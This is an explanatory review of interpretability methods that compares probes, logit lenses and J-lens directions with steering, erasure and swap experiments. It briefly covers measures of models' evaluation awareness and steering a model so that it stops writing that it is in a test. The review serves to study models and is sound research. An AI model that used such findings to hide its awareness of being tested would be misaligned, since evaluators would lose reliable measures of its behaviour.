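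Average rank does have the advantage of being harder to rig by training on the benchmark itself. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of 24 reasoning tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a model to first place. The median model would need 13 tasks under the mean score, 12 under majority voting between pairs of models, and 22 under the mean win rate, which normally gives the same order as average rank.

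One kind of probe that does badly on one model can also change a ranking based on averages. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) fitted five kinds of probe to predict how well the writer of a text knows a foreign language. Larger models generally did better when judged by their best probes. But a 4B model beat an 8B model from the same family when scores were averaged over all layers and probes. This happened because linear regression did unusually badly on the 8B model. Without linear regression, the 8B model led by 0.002, which is too small a gap to support a ranking.

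Averaging several measures doesn't help if they measure different things. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, including probe scores, the models' own classifications and how much a prompt's framing changed their safety behaviour. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. The probe scores and the models' own classifications had a rank correlation of −0.11, so the ranking from a combined score would depend largely on which measures it included.

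## Whether the model uses what a readout finds

A high score can't show that a model uses the information a readout finds. Suppose two entries of an activation both hold +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the later layers use only the first entry. A readout of the second entry has an AUROC of 1, yet changing that entry wouldn't affect the model's behaviour. Researchers have to change the activation while the model runs to find out which entry it uses.

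### Three ways to change an activation

Let *h* be an activation and *v* a direction of length 1.

- Steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
- Erasing replaces *h* with *h* − (*v · h*)*v*, so that every activation scores zero along the direction.
- Swapping gives the activation a component from another input, or exchanges its components along two directions.

If steering changes the model's behaviour, the direction can influence that behaviour. The model may still not rely on it in ordinary use, because a large α can push the activation far outside its normal range. Erasing tests ordinary reliance more directly, but a negative result is ambiguous. If the later layers in the example responded to the sign of the two entries' sum, erasing either entry would leave that sign unchanged, so the model would behave as before even though it uses both. Swapping usually keeps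 the activation closer to normal values, but the researcher needs to know what to swap in.

All three tests need a comparison with a random direction of the same length and a check that the model still writes sensible text.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark ran an early test of this kind in 2023 with LLaMA-2 models. To find out where to intervene, they gave the 13B model a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a true statement about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement or at its full stop strongly affected whether the model called the statement true.

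They then steered at these positions. Each prompt listed Spanish words with proposed translations and verdicts, and ended with a translation for the model to judge. They added the direction when the statement was false and subtracted it when it was true. If *D* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

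For example, suppose *D* is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones. If steering raises *D* for false statements to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. Each cell below gives the number for difference-in-means first, then the number for logistic regression.

| Fitting data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
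|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.13 | 0.90, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.89, 0.99 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85, 0.33 | 0.97, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.95, 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.28 | 0.79, 0.27 | 0.67, 0.61 | 1.01, 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.07 | 0.53, 0.13 | 0.66, 0.54 | 1.03, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.05 | 0.54, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.18 | 0.27, 0.46 |

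Over the first four rows, difference-in-means averages 0.72 in the 13B model and logistic regression averages 0.24. In the 70B model the averages are 0.83 and 0.79, and logistic regression scores higher in two of the eight comparisons. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, much as they tied at detecting concepts in AxBench, so their accuracy did not predict the large gap in the 13B model.

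Part of that gap may come from the length of the steering vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it would move the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. For difference-in-means, the resulting vector is the full mean difference, but for logistic regression it is only the part of that difference along the probe's direction, which is shorter. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.3, the logistic-regression vector would be 30% as long. Steering with both directions at several strengths would show how much length matters.

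The directions in the last row were fitted to nonfactual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, but the difference-in-means direction still had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, which may explain the effect. A direction can therefore change a model's true-or-false answers without being a reliable readout of truth.

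### The most accurate direction barely steered

*How Language Models Choose Sides* tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. One instruction went into the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and the other into the user's message. With only one instruction present, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. With both present, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged across models from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

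The researchers then fitted readouts to tell from an activation which of the two instructions the model's answer follows. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. The whitened scores for the other two models come from generated tokens, the last one in Qwen2.5-7B and the first one in gpt-oss-20b. By its last token, Qwen has already followed one instruction or the other, so its score of 0.95 does not measure prediction. The table gives balanced accuracy at each method's best layer.

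| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Whitened difference-in-means | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Prompt metadata only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The metadata classifier takes as input which pair of instructions the prompt contains, how each is phrased, and which one is in the system prompt. It does about as well as difference-in-means in all three models, so an accuracy of 0.81 is little evidence that difference-in-means found anything beyond these features of the prompt. The whitened direction scores 16 to 20 points higher than the metadata classifier, and accuracy was at chance when the labels were shuffled.

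Even the whitened readout doesn't seem to detect a general signal for obeying the system prompt. When the researchers fitted it to one category of instruction and tested it on others, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b.

The three directions in Llama-3.1-8B are far from parallel. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine is 0.022 between difference-in-means and its whitened version, 0.069 between difference-in-means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the whitened version and logistic regression. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the average would be about 0.012. Difference-in-means and its whitened version are therefore almost at right angles, which can happen because whitening turns a direction away from features that vary widely.

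For the steering experiment, the researchers chose four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They fitted a logistic-regression probe to each conflict, averaged the four probes' directions, and added the result to Llama's activations at layer 12.

| Direction added | Strength | Share of intact answers that follow the system prompt |
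|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.132 |
| Whitened difference-in-means | – | 0.156 |
| One conflict's logistic-regression direction | 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean of the four directions | 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four directions | 7 | 0.530 |

The whitened direction gave the best separation at this layer on the same four conflicts, but adding it raised compliance by only 0.024, which could be chance with 768 answers per setting. It also caused refusals and repetition. A likely reason is that its weights partly cancel noise. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding the whitened direction (1, −0.9) raises the concept by 1.9 units and lowers the unrelated feature by 0.9. Cancelling that feature helps a readout, but changing it in the activations may disrupt the model.

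Averaging probably helps because it strengthens what the four directions share and weakens what is specific to one conflict. A single logistic-regression probe fitted to all the conflicts had a direction close to this mean, but it steered less well. The researchers attribute the weaker steering to the conflicts with the largest differences in activation, which dominated the fit.

They counted only intact answers because broken text can pass an automatic check. At one setting, the jointly fitted probe seemed to raise compliance to 0.276, but 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops. Intact answers can also pass wrongly. In one example, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the steered model wrote in the future tense ("You will not be able to…"), but the answer counted as compliant because the check looked mainly for past-tense verbs.

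The steering result comes from one model and four conflicts. In each conflict, either instruction could go in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, which gives eight combinations, and compliance stayed near zero in two of them. The figure of 0.530 comes from the best of several steering strengths. The researchers did not steer with plain difference-in-means, so their result doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark's finding that this method steers better than logistic regression. It does show that accuracy is a poor predictor of which direction will steer.

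### Steering towards an answer the lens doesn't find

The opposite mismatch occurs when a direction steers well but a readout can't find the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. The vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the task.

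Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, expecting steering to fail wherever the logit lens found no answer. Nadaf counted steering as successful if its accuracy was above 10%, and counted the lens as successful if the right token was among its top ten more than 10% of the time at some layer.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
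| Lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The lower-left cell has the cases Nadaf did not expect. For capitals in base Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens score never rose above 0.056. The three cases in the upper-right cell contradict Nadaf's claim that steering did at least as well as the lens for every task and model.

The comparison is not fully direct, because the lens scores come from the unsteered model. The score of 0.056 is from the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. So the unsteered model rarely ranked the expected token in its top ten, and there may have been no answer for the lens to find. The function vector seems to supply an instruction at an early layer, and later layers then compute the answer.

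The scoring also differs, which may matter a lot. Steering received credit if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens had to rank one specific token highly at one position. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered model, the lens's score for capitals reached only 0.078. If that measurement included the last layer, the steered model's own top ten predictions rarely contained the expected token either, although most of its answers counted as correct. The answer may often have come a token or two later, or in a different form, such as with a space before it.

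Two more checks used stronger readouts. A restricted tuned lens closed the gap in only one of 14 cases (a slightly broader count than the table's). But this lens could only rescale and shift each entry of the activation, so it couldn't correct a rotation like the one in the cat-and-dog example. A small neural network, tested against random labels, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In those five, the unsteered activations contained the answer in a form the logit lens couldn't read. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the network ranked the first letter of a word among its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

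Function vectors are difference-in-means directions, and a lens can turn them into words. Even for vectors that steered the model with more than 90% accuracy, these words were mostly meaningless fragments, so someone who judged the vectors by their words would have rejected them.

### When the output layer lags behind

The model's output matrix is also a readout, and it has to be learned. He et al. separate what an activation contains from what the matrix can read from it by keeping the activation fixed and swapping in the matrix from another stage of training. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe for subject number was nearly perfect while the model's output was still at chance. On those same activations, even the best matrix from any intermediate stage stayed at chance. The activations therefore contained subject number, but not along the direction that separates "is" from "are" in any of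 those matrices.

At step 1,000 in Pythia-1B, swapping in the final matrix raised the share of correct verb choices from 0.800 to 0.925. But the matrix's coordinates can drift during training, and when He and colleagues rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible, the share fell to 0.566. The evidence from ordinary text is stronger. When predicting the next token from step-256 activations, the step-1,000 matrix had a loss 1.50 nats lower than the step-256 matrix, and swapping in a matrix from another stage still helped after the same kind of rotation.

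He et al. also ran an erasure test on the output matrix, rebuilding it from a set of learned features without the eight that contributed most to the verb choice. Accuracy on the step-1,000 activations fell from 0.900 to 0.487, while removing similar random features instead gave 0.931. The test shows which parts of the matrix turn the activation into a verb, but not which information the earlier layers use.

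To test whether the output matrix's learning speed causes the model's output to lag behind the probe, researchers trained small models that differed only in how fast that matrix learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between probe and output. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal speed and by step 2,048 at a quarter of that speed, and the final losses were nearly equal. A lagging output matrix is therefore mainly a problem early in training. A gap in a finished model needs another explanation, such as the badly placed threshold in the model that always answered YES.

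### Swapping one word for another

The J-lens direction for a word is based on average effects over many prompts, so the model may not use that direction on a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with swaps in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the part of the activation that lies in the plane of two word directions, wrote it as a weighted sum of those directions, and exchanged the weights. If "spider" has a weight of 3 and "ant" has 0.5, the swap gives "spider" 0.5 and "ant" 3, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

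Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the prompt, but swapping the two in the model's activations changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, this kind of swap made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

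A second experiment tested whether the model uses the same direction for different tasks. If it does, swapping "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to China's. Over 16 tasks about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps failed most often where the original word was only weakly present in the activation, as with number words. The model may not use the number-word directions, or it may represent numbers along directions that the lens doesn't capture.

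The answer could have changed merely because the "spider" direction already contains some of "8". In that case, swapping the animals should start to work at the same depth as swapping the answers, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it took effect about 17% earlier. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, accepts this as good evidence against that explanation, though in a replication on Qwen3.6-27B the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts.

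Gurnee and colleagues also split a difference-in-means direction for the intermediate concept into a combination of up to 25 J-lens directions, which accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they held the relevant J-lens components at their normal values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6%. Most of a difference-in-means direction can therefore have little to do with the behaviour in question.

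The clearest separation of encoding from use comes from eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens list about equally often in all four tasks. Swapping it for "French" had different effects:

| Task | After the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | The answer changes from Spanish to French |
| Name a famous author in that language | The answer changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
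| Continue the passage | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Detect a sentence in another language | The model still notices an inserted French sentence |

The same readable word was therefore causal in two tasks but not in the other two. The model must encode that the passage is Spanish to continue it, but it seems to use a representation of the language that this swap doesn't change.

Information can also affect behaviour without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

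On questions with an intermediate step, erasing the J-lens direction for that step changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Yet the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best. In the instruction-conflict study, too, the best predictor was not the best means of control.

Errors in a lens matter more for interventions than for reading. According to the review, erasing an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the error. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, an online tool for open models, notes that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and work better when applied at fewer layers. Long answers create another problem, because if steering stops a model from writing that it is in a test, later behaviour may change because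 that sentence is missing from the text, whatever the model had represented before. Swaps that change a one-word answer avoid this problem.

### Which readout suits which claim

| Claim | Readout to start with | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The information is encoded | Logistic regression or whitened difference-in-means | Accuracy on new cases, above text and metadata baselines |
| The model expresses it | The model's own output scores | A preference for the right answer, with a fitted threshold for yes-or-no questions |
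| The model uses it | Difference-in-means or a J-lens direction | A change in behaviour after a swap or erasure, larger than for a random direction |

A fitted probe is better than a lens for showing that information is encoded, because a word missing from the lens's output is weak evidence that the information is missing from the activations. If the probe will be used on prompts that differ from its fitting data, plain difference-in-means is also worth testing.

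A readout only supplies a direction to test, and the test is needed to show that the model uses the information. Difference-in-means is a sensible first candidate because it steered well in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, and the J-lens has the advantage of needing no labelled examples. Neither is reliable enough to be the only one tested, since the direction that worked on instruction conflicts was an average of logistic-regression probes. A positive result applies only to the behaviour tested, as the Spanish passages show.
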